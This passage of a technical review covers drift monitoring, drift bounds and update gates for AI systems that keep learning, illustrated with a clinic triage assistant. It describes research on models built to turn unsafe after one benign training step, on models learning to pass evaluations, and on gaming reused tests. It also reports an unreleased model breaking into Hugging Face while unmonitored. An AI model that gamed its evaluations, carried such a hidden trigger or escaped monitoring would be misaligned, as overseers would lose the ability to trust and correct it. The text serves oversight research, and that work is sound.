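The CUSUM calculation assumes that the clinic learns at once whether a message was urgent. In practice, the clinic may find out two weeks later, when a hospital letter arrives, or never. Sadeghian and colleagues describe this as two clocks. With a label delay of $\tau$, any statistic that depends on correct answers at time $t$ describes the system as it was at $t - \tau$, while statistics on the inputs are up to date. At the clinic, two weeks of label delay and two and a half weeks of detection delay add up to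 four and a half weeks, by which time an assistant that misses 8% of 40 urgent messages a week will have missed about 14.

Engineers can estimate some quantities without new labels, but only under assumptions about what has changed. Under covariate shift, they can reweight old labelled examples to resemble the new inputs, provided the old examples cover every kind of input that now arrives. Under label shift, they can estimate how common each label now is. Suppose the assistant flags 98% of urgent messages and 5% of the rest, and the share it flags rises from 14.3% to 23.6%. The share of urgent messages, $\pi$, then satisfies $0.98\pi + 0.05(1-\pi) = 0.236$, so it has doubled from 10% to 20%. But if patients have instead begun to describe routine problems more dramatically, this estimate is wrong. Nightly fine-tuning can also change the 98% and the 5%, so the clinic would have to measure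 them again after each update.

Concept drift is the hardest case. After the drug warning, patients send the same messages and the assistant gives the same replies, so no method that looks only at inputs and outputs can detect the problem.

Even a few true labels can help a great deal in detecting harmful drift. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to predict the missing labels and a small set of true labels to correct the bias in those predictions. Its bound on false alarms holds however bad the predictions are, though bad predictions slow detection.

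In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) monitor image classifiers that keep adjusting their own weights. Their method needs no new labels because it uses the model's uncertainty as a stand-in for its errors. Its guarantee assumes that the share of uncertain but correct answers has not risen above its original level by more than the share of confident but wrong answers. Under severe image noise, the alarm came within 25 steps for every adaptation method they tested. It also caught a model that they had deliberately trained too fast, until it put every image in the same class. But verifying this assumption requires labels, and the researchers warn that the delays may still be too long where late detection could have serious consequences.

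### Harmful shift rather than any shift

Many shifts in the data do no harm. If a model separates two classes cleanly, one class can fall from 70% to 30% of cases without much effect on the model's accuracy. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore test whether the error rate has risen by more than a chosen tolerance.

One drift-monitoring method computes an upper bound on the error rate before deployment and a lower bound on the error rate since. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus a set tolerance. The lower bound is valid at all times simultaneously, so a team can check it after each message and still keep the probability of ever having a false alarm below a chosen limit, such as 5%. The method makes no assumption about the kind of shift, but it needs true labels, which may arrive late.

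When the data keep drifting, the method tracks the average error rate since deployment, so a long good record can hide a recent decline. If the assistant missed 2% of urgent messages for a year and then began to miss 8%, the average would take another year to pass 5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every time step, which detects recent changes much faster. But the guarantee is weaker, because false alarms will eventually occur and the team can control only the average time between them.

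### Testing language models for behavioural shift

Prompts to a language model rarely have a single right answer, so a monitor needs to track something other than accuracy. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that gives the same prompts to the original model and the current one, and uses a scoring program to rate each reply for a behaviour such as toxicity. A small neural network, trained on earlier replies, makes a series of bets on how the two models' scores will differ, starting with a stake of 1. The test reports a change if the stake reaches 20. If the models behave alike, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. An auditor needs only the models' outputs, and can set a tolerance $\epsilon$ for differences too small to matter.

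The researchers fine-tuned three models of 7–8 billion parameters to remove their safety training, saving 10 checkpoints of each. Even for the checkpoints closest to the original, the test detected the change in almost 80% of runs, using up to 2,000 prompts per run. False positives stayed below 5%. In another experiment, they trained Llama 3 on groups of unrelated tasks, and toxicity rose. One of these versions, trained partly on describing code and detecting stereotypes, became more toxic than a version deliberately tuned to refuse less.

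A few hundred prompts are often enough, so the clinic could run such a test every night. But nightly tests at the 5% level could produce up to 18 false alarms a year. To expect at most one, the clinic would have to wait until the stake reached 365 instead of 20 before raising an alarm, which takes more prompts. It should also compare each version with the version it originally tested, because a comparison with yesterday's version could miss a slow decline. Richter and colleagues note that the test is not designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors, which make a model misbehave only on a rare trigger. The test also needs a scoring program, and writing one for behaviours such as deception is still an unsolved problem.

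### The dispute over ChatGPT in 2023

What drift monitoring shows depends heavily on what the monitor measures. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), a famous early attempt to measure change in a language model, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The first edition of the paper reported that GPT-4 had become far worse at judging whether a number was prime, and many readers took this as proof that the model was deteriorating.

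All 500 numbers in the original test were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) after testing GPT-4 on 500 composite numbers. They found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime", so the original test had mostly measured a change in which answer the model favoured. They distinguish a model's capabilities from its behaviour, which further training can change much more easily, and they found no evidence that GPT-4's capabilities had declined.

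Chen and colleagues later added 500 non-primes and still reported a fall in accuracy from 84.0% to 51.1%, about the level of guessing. They picked these non-primes at random, so many were divisible by 2 or 5, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with a factor below 30. The June version had also stopped showing its working, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. So the model's responses to this prompt did change, but the size of the drop is a poor measure of lost mathematical ability.

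The programming test had a similar flaw. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran unedited and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With the marks removed, the share rose from 52% to 70%. A developer reading the code would have noticed an improvement, even though the same update would have broken a company's software that ran the code automatically.

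Averages can also hide changes that cancel out. On a medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about four percentage points, but 12% of its answers changed, which would matter to a clinic that relied on particular answers.

### Monitoring and retraining in hospitals

Clinical prediction models offer some of the best evidence on drift over several years. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) used 409,307 visits to a children's hospital in Perth to simulate five years of predicting how many patients would need a bed. A model that was never retrained was off by an average of 2.73 beds a day in 2019 and 10.6 in 2024. With weekly retraining, the error in 2024 was 1.79. Changes in the world therefore added about 7.9 beds a day to the original model's error, and weekly retraining reduced the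 2024 error by about 8.8.

A monitor tracking AUROC, the usual accuracy measure, would have shown a much milder decline, from 0.852 to 0.799. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random admitted patient above a random patient who went home. The decline was mild because the model still ranked patients fairly well, even as it increasingly underestimated how many would be admitted. Over the five years, monthly retraining was about as good as weekly, with average errors of 2.73 and 2.57 beds. These results come from replaying one hospital's old records, and nobody acted on the predictions.

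*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* examined records of 143,049 patients at seven hospitals in Toronto. Its monitor detected shifts in demographics, admission sources and laboratory tests without using labels. Continual learning, triggered when the monitor raised an alarm, improved predictions during the COVID-19 pandemic. Both studies suggest that when a model has a narrow task and a clear outcome to predict, continual learning can keep it within its limits better than leaving it unchanged.

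There is much less evidence about monitors in everyday use. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 78 publications that present a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 include no formal evaluation and only nine report one in live production. It also finds that software does most of the detecting, while investigation and response still depend heavily on people.

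### Acting on an alarm

An alarm gives the clinic control only if somebody can act on it. The label delay, the detection delay and the response time must add up to less than the time it takes for the damage to become unacceptable. For changes in the assistant itself, the clinic's morning test avoids most of the four and a half weeks of delay, because the nurses have already labelled the messages. If the assistant missed 8% of them, it would fail about 16 of 200 on the first morning. But the test would not reveal a change in what patients write or in what counts as urgent.

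The best response depends on the cause. Retraining is sensible after concept drift but harmful if the data are corrupt, and the review *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) advises hospitals to find the cause before they retrain. Sadeghian and colleagues tested a policy that chooses between retraining, alerting a person and rolling back. They had predicted that it would never do meaningfully worse than simpler policies, but it did. When retraining cost little, policies that retrained often did best. When it cost more, the new policy beat the main alternatives on four of 13 data streams, within a limited range of costs. On a stream with corrupted data, chosen to show the value of rollback, it did worse than policies that simply retrained. Because the scoring treated all errors as equally bad, these results are a weak guide for a clinic where one missed emergency matters more than many clumsy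 replies.

For a system that is supposed to learn, a detector also has to distinguish wanted from unwanted change. The receptionists' corrections are meant to make replies shorter, so a detector that flagged any change would go off constantly. The clinic must decide in advance which behaviours may change and by how much. Even then, detection alone does not limit change, so an assistant could get steadily worse and still meet the definition, as long as somebody noticed each decline.

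Finally, a monitor needs a reference that stays fixed while the system learns. Schirmer and colleagues found that some adaptation methods make a model more confident over time, so a fixed uncertainty threshold stops working. They recalibrate the threshold for each version on the same 1,000 labelled examples. In products where one language model grades another, a fall in grades may mean that either the product or the grader has changed. Li has the grader regularly re-mark a fixed set of answers that people have already marked, so a change in those grades can come only from the grader. This correctly identified a silent change of grader version in all 60 runs. The risk of mistaking a changed measure for a change in performance is greater in systems that revise their own evaluation criteria. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points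 out that higher scores in such systems may reflect a changed measure instead of better performance.

A frozen reference has the opposite weakness, because it goes out of date. *PromptOps* (2026) describes how an unchanged grader's scores can diverge from human reviewers' judgments just because users bring new kinds of cases. The clinic would therefore have to add newly labelled messages to its morning test, keep the old ones, and revise old labels when medical advice changes. It should also record each revision and rerun the tested version on the new set. Otherwise, if the new set is harder, the clinic may take lower scores to mean that the assistant has got worse.

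## Limiting how far a system may move from its tested version

An assistant can get steadily worse while its monitors work perfectly, so the clinic might want a stricter definition of control. On this definition, people control a learning system if it stays within a set distance of its tested version and if crossing the limit triggers an agreed response. With $f_0$ for the tested version, $f_t$ for today's and $d$ for some measure of distance, the requirement is

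$$d(f_t, f_0) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } t$$

Reaching the limit might trigger a new evaluation or a halt. The clinic and the vendor would have to agree on what a halt means. The vendor could freeze the weights, which leaves the clinic with a system at the edge of its limit, or go back to the tested version, which loses everything the assistant has learned since.

### The Oxford proposal

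In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggested drift bounds for models that learn during use, along with three other measures. Developers would log what a model learned from deployment, so that investigators could later work out how its behaviour changed. They would also separate stable components, which carry the safety behaviour, from "plastic" components, which learn. Regulators would certify models continuously instead of approving them once, with a real-time view of their behaviour.

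The clinic could build a crude version of the separation today by using a frozen model to decide which messages are urgent and a second model, which learns from corrections, to write the replies. The receptionists could then shorten replies without affecting which messages reach the nurse, although the second model might still drop the advice to call an ambulance. Separation inside a single language model is much harder because learning adjusts the same weights that produce the safety behaviour.

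Continuous checking takes a lot of computation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable models adds roughly 20% to the computation. The monitoring uses classifiers that sample every token and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Frequent evaluation can also become less reliable because, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, a model that learns from being evaluated may learn to pass evaluations instead of learning to be safe. The Initiative describes none of its four measures as fully developed, and it leaves open how to measure a system's distance from its tested version.

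### Three distances

The simplest choice is the distance between the current and tested weights, $\lVert \theta_t - \theta_0 \rVert$, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A vendor can compute it in seconds without any test messages, but it can be a poor measure of how much the system's behavior has changed. For example, suppose a model multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. In version A the weights are 1 and 1, and in version B they are 0.01 and 100. Both versions return their input unchanged, yet their weights are about 99 apart. Adding just 0.01 to B's first weight, however, doubles every output.

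The second option is to compare the probabilities that the two versions give to each possible output. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D(P_t \,\|\, P_0) = \sum_y P_t(y) \ln \frac{P_t(y)}{P_0(y)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two versions behave identically. Suppose the tested assistant passed a certain urgent message to the nurse 99% of the time and today's version does so 95% of the time. The divergence is $0.95 \ln(0.95/0.99) + 0.05 \ln(0.05/0.01) \approx 0.041$. Suppose also that the tested version opened half its replies with "Hello" and half with "Hi", and that today's version uses "Hi" 90% of the time. The divergence for greetings is about 0.37, nine times as large, although the change in greeting would not matter to anyone at the clinic.

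The divergence depends on which version is put first. If the probability of a reply rises from one in a million to one in twenty, the divergence is about 0.49 with today's version first and only 0.05 with the tested version first. A safety limit should therefore put today's version first, because the divergence then grows much more when the system starts giving replies that the tested version almost never gave. To estimate the divergence, the vendor samples replies from today's version and compares how probable each one is under both versions. The clinic can't do this on its own, because it sees only the replies.

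Averaging the divergence over many messages can also hide a dangerous change. If the chance of missing one rare kind of emergency rises from 1% to 99%, the divergence on messages about that emergency is 4.5. But if they make up one message in a thousand, they add only 0.0045 to the average.

The third distance is the change in scores on a fixed test set, such as the nurses' 200 messages. It measures what the clinic cares about, but only on the test messages. Because these are all urgent, an assistant that sent every message to the nurse would still score 200 out of 200, even though its outputs had changed greatly. Scores can also jump when outputs barely change. If the software always acts on the likelier label, and the probability of "urgent" for some message falls from 51% to 49%, the divergence is only 0.0008 but the assistant now misses the message.

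For the clinic, test scores are the best basis for the most important limits. The output distance can detect changes that no test covers, but its limit should be looser because much of what it detects will be harmless.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests looking inside the model as well. If researchers could identify, say, the 50 internal features that implement refusal, a developer could check that they were intact after every batch of updates, and might detect a change before it affected the model's behaviour. But current methods for finding such features assume a fixed model, and there are no mature methods for tracking them as a model learns.

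### A limit over many updates

How quickly small updates reach the limit depends on whether they point in the same direction. Suppose each night's fine-tuning moves the weights by one unit and the limit is 10 units. The assistant reaches the limit in 10 nights if all the changes point the same way, but takes about 100 if they point in unrelated directions and partly cancel. Consistent pressure, such as the receptionists' preference for brevity, therefore moves the assistant to the limit much faster than random variation does.

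A vendor can also build the limit into training. A common method adds a penalty to the loss, giving $L(\theta) + \beta D(P_\theta \,\|\, P_0)$, and the penalty grows as the system moves away from the tested version. This discourages drift but does not prevent it, and it works only on the inputs the vendor uses to compute the penalty.

If the assistant passes a re-evaluation, the vendor will want to measure later changes from the new version. After ten such resets, the assistant could have moved ten times the limit from the version the clinic bought without ever breaking the rule. The clinic therefore also needs a second, wider limit that is always measured from the original version.

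### Identical models that diverge after one update

All three distances describe a version that already exists, but the clinic also wants to know what tonight's update will do. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that nobody can find this out by asking the model questions, however many they ask.

The two-weight model shows why. Before the update, no test of inputs and outputs could distinguish version A from version B. Both versions are then trained on the same example, in which the right answer to the input 1 is 0.9, with half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.01. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight. In version A, both weights move from 1 to 0.999, and the model now multiplies its input by 0.998. In version B, the second weight is 100, so the first moves a hundred times as far as in version A, from 0.01 to −0.09,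 and the model now multiplies its input by about −9.

Bakman and colleagues generalise this. They start with a list of forbidden input-output pairs, such as a request for bomb-making instructions and a helpful answer, and call a model aligned if it produces none of them. Take an aligned network that would stay aligned after a gradient step on some set of data. They prove that it has a twin that gives the same output for every input but produces a chosen forbidden output after one step on the same data. The data can be entirely harmless. To build the twin, they write the network's last layer as two matrices and insert an invertible matrix $A$ and its inverse between them:

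$$W_2 W_1 x = (W_2 A)(A^{-1} W_1)\,x$$

The two sides are equal for every $x$, so $A$ doesn't change the outputs. But it does change the gradients, and with the right $A$ the next step leads to the forbidden output. In a second theorem, Bakman and colleagues show that if the layer has $h$ hidden units, a single step can lead to up to $h-1$ forbidden outputs.

The proof covers one gradient step with squared loss on those last two linear layers, in a simplified network that approximates the original. It also assumes that the model makes some error on the update data and that the forbidden input is at least slightly related to that data. Language models normally train with a different loss and for many steps, so the theorem does not apply to them directly.

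The researchers therefore also trained fragile versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B to behave well with their current weights but badly after one simulated training step on 32 ordinary instruction-following examples. On about 500 harmful requests, the fragile Llama model gave safe responses 95% of the time before the update and 8.5% after it. Its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 55% to 6% because it began giving dishonest answers, and in a privacy test it recovered all the information it was supposed to have forgotten. The ordinary Llama model hardly changed after the same step.

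The fragile Llama model's safe responses fell to 22% after an update on examples from another instruction-following collection, but stayed at 92% after an update on mathematics problems. With a step size one-tenth as large, the training method no longer produced models that passed the first tests but failed after the update.

Bakman and colleagues don't claim that such extreme fragility arises in normal training, and the stability of the ordinary models suggests it is at least uncommon. A clinic has more reason to worry if it downloads a model from an unknown source than if it buys one from the vendor that trained it. Thorough enough testing might also expose the fragile language models, unlike the twins in the proof. The researchers reply that whoever trains such a model can include any known test in the training.

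The result means that a good score on the day of purchase, even on a perfect test, cannot guarantee good behaviour after an update. Bakman and colleagues conclude that certifiers have to examine the weights, the update rule or the behaviour after updating. Examining behaviour after updating is the most practical option for the clinic, whose morning test already checks each updated version, though repeated approvals introduce their own errors. Trying out a single update before the sale would be a much weaker check, because the fragile Llama model would have looked safe if the vendor had tried an update with mathematics problems.

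### Bounded and readable updates

Some AI safety researchers distinguish learning systems by two properties of their updates, both of which are matters of degree. Updates are bounded if they cannot take the system arbitrarily far from the version that evaluators tested, and unbounded otherwise. They are readable if people can see what the system has learned, as with notes in plain language, and opaque otherwise, as with most changes to weights.

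Updates can also have one of these properties without the other. A notes file that grows forever is readable but unbounded, while a small LoRA add-on with a cap on its size is bounded but opaque. Updates to the clinic's assistant are both unbounded and opaque, because the vendor fine-tunes all its weights every night without limiting how much they change.

The same researchers think companies are somewhat unlikely to release general-purpose agents with unbounded, opaque updates to the public. If such an agent's goals changed, nobody could read the change in a text file or undo it by deleting the memories responsible. If many copies shared an opaque memory, a bad goal could also spread between them unnoticed. The researchers think companies will be especially cautious if agents with readable memories prove good enough for most office work.

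They also describe pressures against limiting updates. They expect open-source developers to release agents with unbounded updates once continual learning is widespread. If those agents are much more capable, commercial developers will have a reason to do the same. Notes in plain language may also be inadequate for the hardest work, such as mathematics or cancer research. Companies might then keep their unbounded systems for internal use and trusted partners, and sell tested snapshots to everyone else.

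Internal use also has risks. According to Constantin, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Readable updates are not a complete solution either, because an agent that keeps everything it has learned in text files can copy those files much more easily than its weights.

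### When developers re-evaluate a changed model

The large developers have published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons. The frameworks' rules for repeating an evaluation are the closest existing equivalent to a drift bound for general-purpose models.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December 2026, the company publishes a report on the risks of its deployed models every three to six months. Two events require an extra analysis in between:

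- Anthropic publicly deploys a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public;
- it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of serious misalignment or automated research than those it has analysed, in which case it has 30 days to publish.

Both triggers depend on the company's judgement instead of a measured distance from the tested version. They suit models that stay frozen between releases, but would work badly for one that keeps learning. If a public model gradually stopped refusing dangerous requests, it might be no more capable than before, and there would be no new deployment to set off the first trigger. The next scheduled report could be six months away.

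Earlier frameworks gave numbers for how much a model could change before retesting. Anthropic's October 2024 framework called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements after the main training. The time limit had been three months, but the company found that this led teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, aimed to evaluate models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

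Compute is easy to measure, but it reflects how much training was done and is a poor guide to how behaviour changes. For example, the single step that broke the fragile Llama model took almost no computation.

Anthropic has also changed what it commits to do when its models reach a capability threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic commits to delay only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, though it may still pause at other times.

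OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers incremental updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability. It also covers changes in how people can use a model, such as allowing fine-tuning, if those changes mean the earlier safety reports no longer apply. In August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting the framework, after finding that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack capability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, further evaluations had convinced the company by 1 September that Astra met the threshold, which requires stronger safeguards.

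In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided the company's safeguards into three stages: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. A model that trained on its customers' messages would be in the first and last stages at once.

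## Approving updates one at a time, and the errors that add up

A drift bound lets updates take effect until the total change is too large. The clinic could instead insist on approving each one. Under this definition, people control a learning system if no update takes effect until it passes an update gate. The gate may be a person, an automatic test or both. The clinic's morning test would become a gate if the vendor's software held back each new version until it passed the test. At Cursor, Jackson and colleagues already do something similar by checking each new version of the coding model for significant regressions before they deploy it.

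Every gate makes mistakes, though, and a system that keeps learning gives it many chances to make them.

### How a gate's errors add up

A gate's false acceptance rate is the share of harmful updates it lets through, and its true acceptance rate is the share of good updates it lets through. Both matter, because a gate that rejects everything never accepts a harmful update but also stops the system from learning.

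For updates that leave the assistant missing 1.5% of urgent messages, the clinic's morning test has a false acceptance rate of about 5%. If the vendor's software proposes 50 such updates in a year, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$$

and on average 2.5 of them do. This calculation treats the 50 results as independent. Because the clinic reuses the same messages, the results will tend to go together. If the assistant has started to miss a kind of message that the test doesn't cover, the gate will pass it every time.

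A new version every five hours means about 1,750 decisions a year. If 1% of those updates were harmful, a gate with a 5% false acceptance rate would have about a 59% chance of passing at least one of them. An operator who doesn't know how many updates are harmful might plan for the worst case, in which all of them are. To keep the yearly chance of accepting any harmful update below 5%, the false acceptance rate would then have to be about one in 35,000.

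The clinic could require a perfect result on 460 messages instead of 200, which would cut the false acceptance rate from 5% to 0.1%. But a good version that misses only one urgent message in a thousand would then pass 63% of the time instead of 82%. To improve both rates at once, the clinic would need many more messages and a rule that allows a few misses.

### Bio-creep

Quality can also decline even when every approval follows the rules. Some drug trials only require a new drug to be not much worse than an existing one. If each new drug is compared with the previous one, small losses can accumulate, which statisticians call bio-creep. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the same process for diagnostic software. They measured sensitivity, the share of ill patients the software detects, and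 specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than five percentage points and at least one rose.

In one simulation, each proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the two measures took turns. Every update was therefore acceptable compared with the version before it, but each pair of updates left both measures 1.25 points lower. In another simulation, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between getting worse and getting better every ten rounds. The final sensitivity depended on what the gate compared each update with:

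| Approval policy | Gradual decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with all approved versions, with an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each update with the original version nearly stopped the gradual decline. But in the other simulation, the software lost much of its earlier improvement, because an update could be much worse than the version before it and still beat the original. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend comparing each update with every version approved so far. Their error budget also limits the expected number of bad approvals, in this case to 0.2 in any 15 rounds.

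This caution can lower performance. When every proposal was a large improvement, accepting everything gave an average sensitivity of 79% over the whole period, compared with about 75% for the policy in the last row of the table. The researchers conclude that no automatic policy of this kind can control errors indefinitely without giving up a lot of improvement. They suggest that experts could review the software thoroughly every couple of years and leave the approvals in between to an automatic policy.

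The guarantees also assume that the patients stay much the same. In a simulation where two versions alternated as the better one, the error-budget policy did slightly worse on average than never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) says more generally that such gates control errors over time only if the data keep coming from the same distribution. In a clinic, flu seasons and new drug warnings can change that distribution.

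Bio-creep is less of a threat to the clinic's emergency test, which applies the same absolute standard every morning. It is more likely when someone compares today's replies with yesterday's, as the manager who reads ten samples before signing off probably does.

### Reusing the same test

The vendor also learns something about the test from each result. If the vendor sees which messages the assistant missed and adds similar ones to the training data, the assistant may soon pass all 200 without getting much better at handling other messages.

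Even reporting only pass or fail reveals some information about the test. Suppose the vendor has a supply of versions that each miss 1.5% of urgent messages, and submits them one after another. One will more likely than not pass within 14 attempts. That version will keep passing if the test reuses the same 200 messages, but it would probably fail the next day if the messages were new every morning.

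Statisticians have worked on this problem since *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014). One solution, from *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), puts a program between the developer and the hidden test data. The program compares the model's scores on the training and test data. If the two are close, the developer sees only the training score, which reveals very little about the test data. If they differ, the developer sees the test score with random noise added. The method can handle only so many bad hypotheses before this protection runs out, and according to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), that number grows only with the square of the size of the test set.

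In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) point out that earlier methods need enormous datasets, which are rare in medicine. Four of the co-authors are from the US Food and Drug Administration. Their gate shows the developer only whether each update was approved. The developer's next proposal can therefore depend on the test data only through earlier approval decisions, so $T$ updates can lead to at most $2^T - 1$ different tests. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error equally among these tests, is valid but very strict. For ten updates, an overall limit of 5% leaves about 0.005% for each test.

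The researchers use the same data more efficiently by passing the error allowance of each approved update on to later ones. They also account for the strong correlation between the test results of successive versions, which are usually similar. In their experiments, these methods kept the error rate within its limit and approved substantially more good updates than a standard correction.

### Scrivens's argument that ordinary gates must fail

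Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether any gate could let a system improve forever while keeping the total risk limited. Let $\delta_n$ be the gate's false acceptance rate at step $n$ and $t_n$ its true acceptance rate. He requires

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \delta_n < \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} t_n = \infty$$

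A constant false acceptance rate of 5% violates the condition on risk, because the sum of the rates over all updates grows without limit. A rate of $0.05/n^2$ for the $n$th update satisfies it, with a total of about 0.08. The condition on true acceptances rules out a gate that meets the condition on risk by eventually rejecting every update.

The argument concerns gates that work as classifiers: they look at some features of an updated system and sort it into "safe" or "unsafe". Scrivens assumes that safe and unsafe updates overlap, so that no set of features occurs only among the safe ones. A gate that accepts almost no unsafe updates must then also reject most of the safe ones. In symbols,

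$$t_n \le C\,\delta_n^{\beta}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1$$

where $C$ depends on how much the two groups overlap. If $\delta_n$ shrinks like $1/n^p$ for some $p$ above 1, and the overlap meets a technical condition, one can choose $\beta$ so that the true acceptance rates also have a finite sum. The system then almost certainly stops improving at some point.

The theorem does not cover every way of limiting risk. If $\delta_n$ shrinks more slowly, for example like $1/(n \ln^2 n)$, a gate might meet both conditions. Scrivens therefore also calculates what a classifier can achieve in a finite number of steps. Suppose the features follow bell curves whose centres are $\Delta$ standard deviations apart. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the best possible gate has

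$$t = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\delta) + \Delta\big)$$

With $\Delta = 1$, a gate that accepts 5% of unsafe updates accepts 26% of safe ones. If the total risk over a million steps is limited to 1, the gate can have a false acceptance rate of one in a million, and it then accepts only about 87 of a million safe updates. Scrivens contrasts this with about 500,000 for a gate that accepts an update only when it can prove the result is safe.

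### Proving safety inside a region of weight space

Scrivens's example of such a gate is the ball verifier. It starts with a robot controller that has passed a full safety test with some margin $m$, the closest the robot came to an obstacle. It also needs a number $L$, called a Lipschitz constant, that limits how far the robot's path can shift for each unit of change in the weights. Any controller whose weights lie within a distance

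$$r = m/L$$

of the tested one will then avoid the obstacles on the tested routes. In one experiment $m$ was 0.326 and $L$ was 44.57, so $r$ was about 0.007. The gate only has to measure a distance, which takes far less time than simulating the robot.

This is a drift bound on the weights, but with a proof that links distance to behaviour. It can distinguish models that give identical answers but respond differently to training, like the two-weight models in the previous section. The model that is more sensitive to small changes has a larger $L$ and so a smaller safe region.

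A single ball leaves little room to learn. In the companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), a small controller had improved by about 3% by the time it neared the edge of its ball. Scrivens's solution is to rerun the full safety test there and draw another ball around the new version. In a simulation of a robot arm, the controller used ten balls to move about 17 times the first ball's radius, with no unsafe updates.

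When Scrivens added obstacles, the margin in one typical run shrank from 0.046 to 0.001. One of five runs had six false acceptances in 400 checks, although the theory guarantees there will be none. That guarantee requires $L$ to be a true upper limit, and here Scrivens had only estimated it. The largest network for which he reports a proved limit had 17,408 weights.

The figure of 500,000 also depends on very small updates. For a controller with 240 weights, Scrivens had to make the updates about 30 times smaller than in his classifier tests before the ball accepted half of them. At the original size, it would have accepted fewer than one in a million. Counting accepted updates therefore exaggerates the verifier's advantage, because each one may achieve very little.

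### How far the premises hold

Scrivens tested 18 classifiers on the robot controller, and all failed his conditions. But they judged updates by the weights or by summary statistics about the weights, which are weak clues to what a controller will do. Two gates that ran the full simulation made no false acceptances. Scrivens replies that these gates effectively ran the demanding safety test that a gate is supposed to replace. His objection matters less to a clinic that can test every version overnight.

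In Scrivens's formula, the number of accepted updates depends heavily on the overlap. It rises from 87 at $\Delta = 1$ to about 40,000 at $\Delta = 3$ and nearly 600,000 at $\Delta = 5$, more than he credits to the verifier. If the overlap comes only from noise in the test, 25 times as many independent test cases would raise $\Delta$ from 1 to 5. More testing helps much less when the updates themselves are close to the line between safe and unsafe. Developers can also reduce the overlap by restricting what an update may change, for example by freezing the model that sorts the clinic's messages. Scrivens accepts that his results may not apply to systems restricted in this way.

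Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, named after a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change useful, show what extra evidence can achieve. Their gate compares each proposed version with the current one and spends part of a fixed error budget on every attempt. With a total budget of 5%, attempt $k$ may use

$$\alpha_k = \frac{0.05}{k(k+1)}$$

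These amounts add up to 5% however long the system runs. If each test is valid given everything that happened before it, the chance of ever accepting an update that brings no improvement is at most 5%, even if the attempts are not independent.

The evidence needed to accept an update grows slowly with the number of attempts. By the formula that Wu and colleagues give for one simple test, an update that improves the score by ten percentage points needs about 2,400 comparisons to have a 90% chance of being accepted if it is the first attempt, and about 6,600 if it is attempt 1,750. A one-point improvement needs a hundred times as many. A company with millions of users might collect that many comparisons, but a clinic with 40 urgent messages a week could not.

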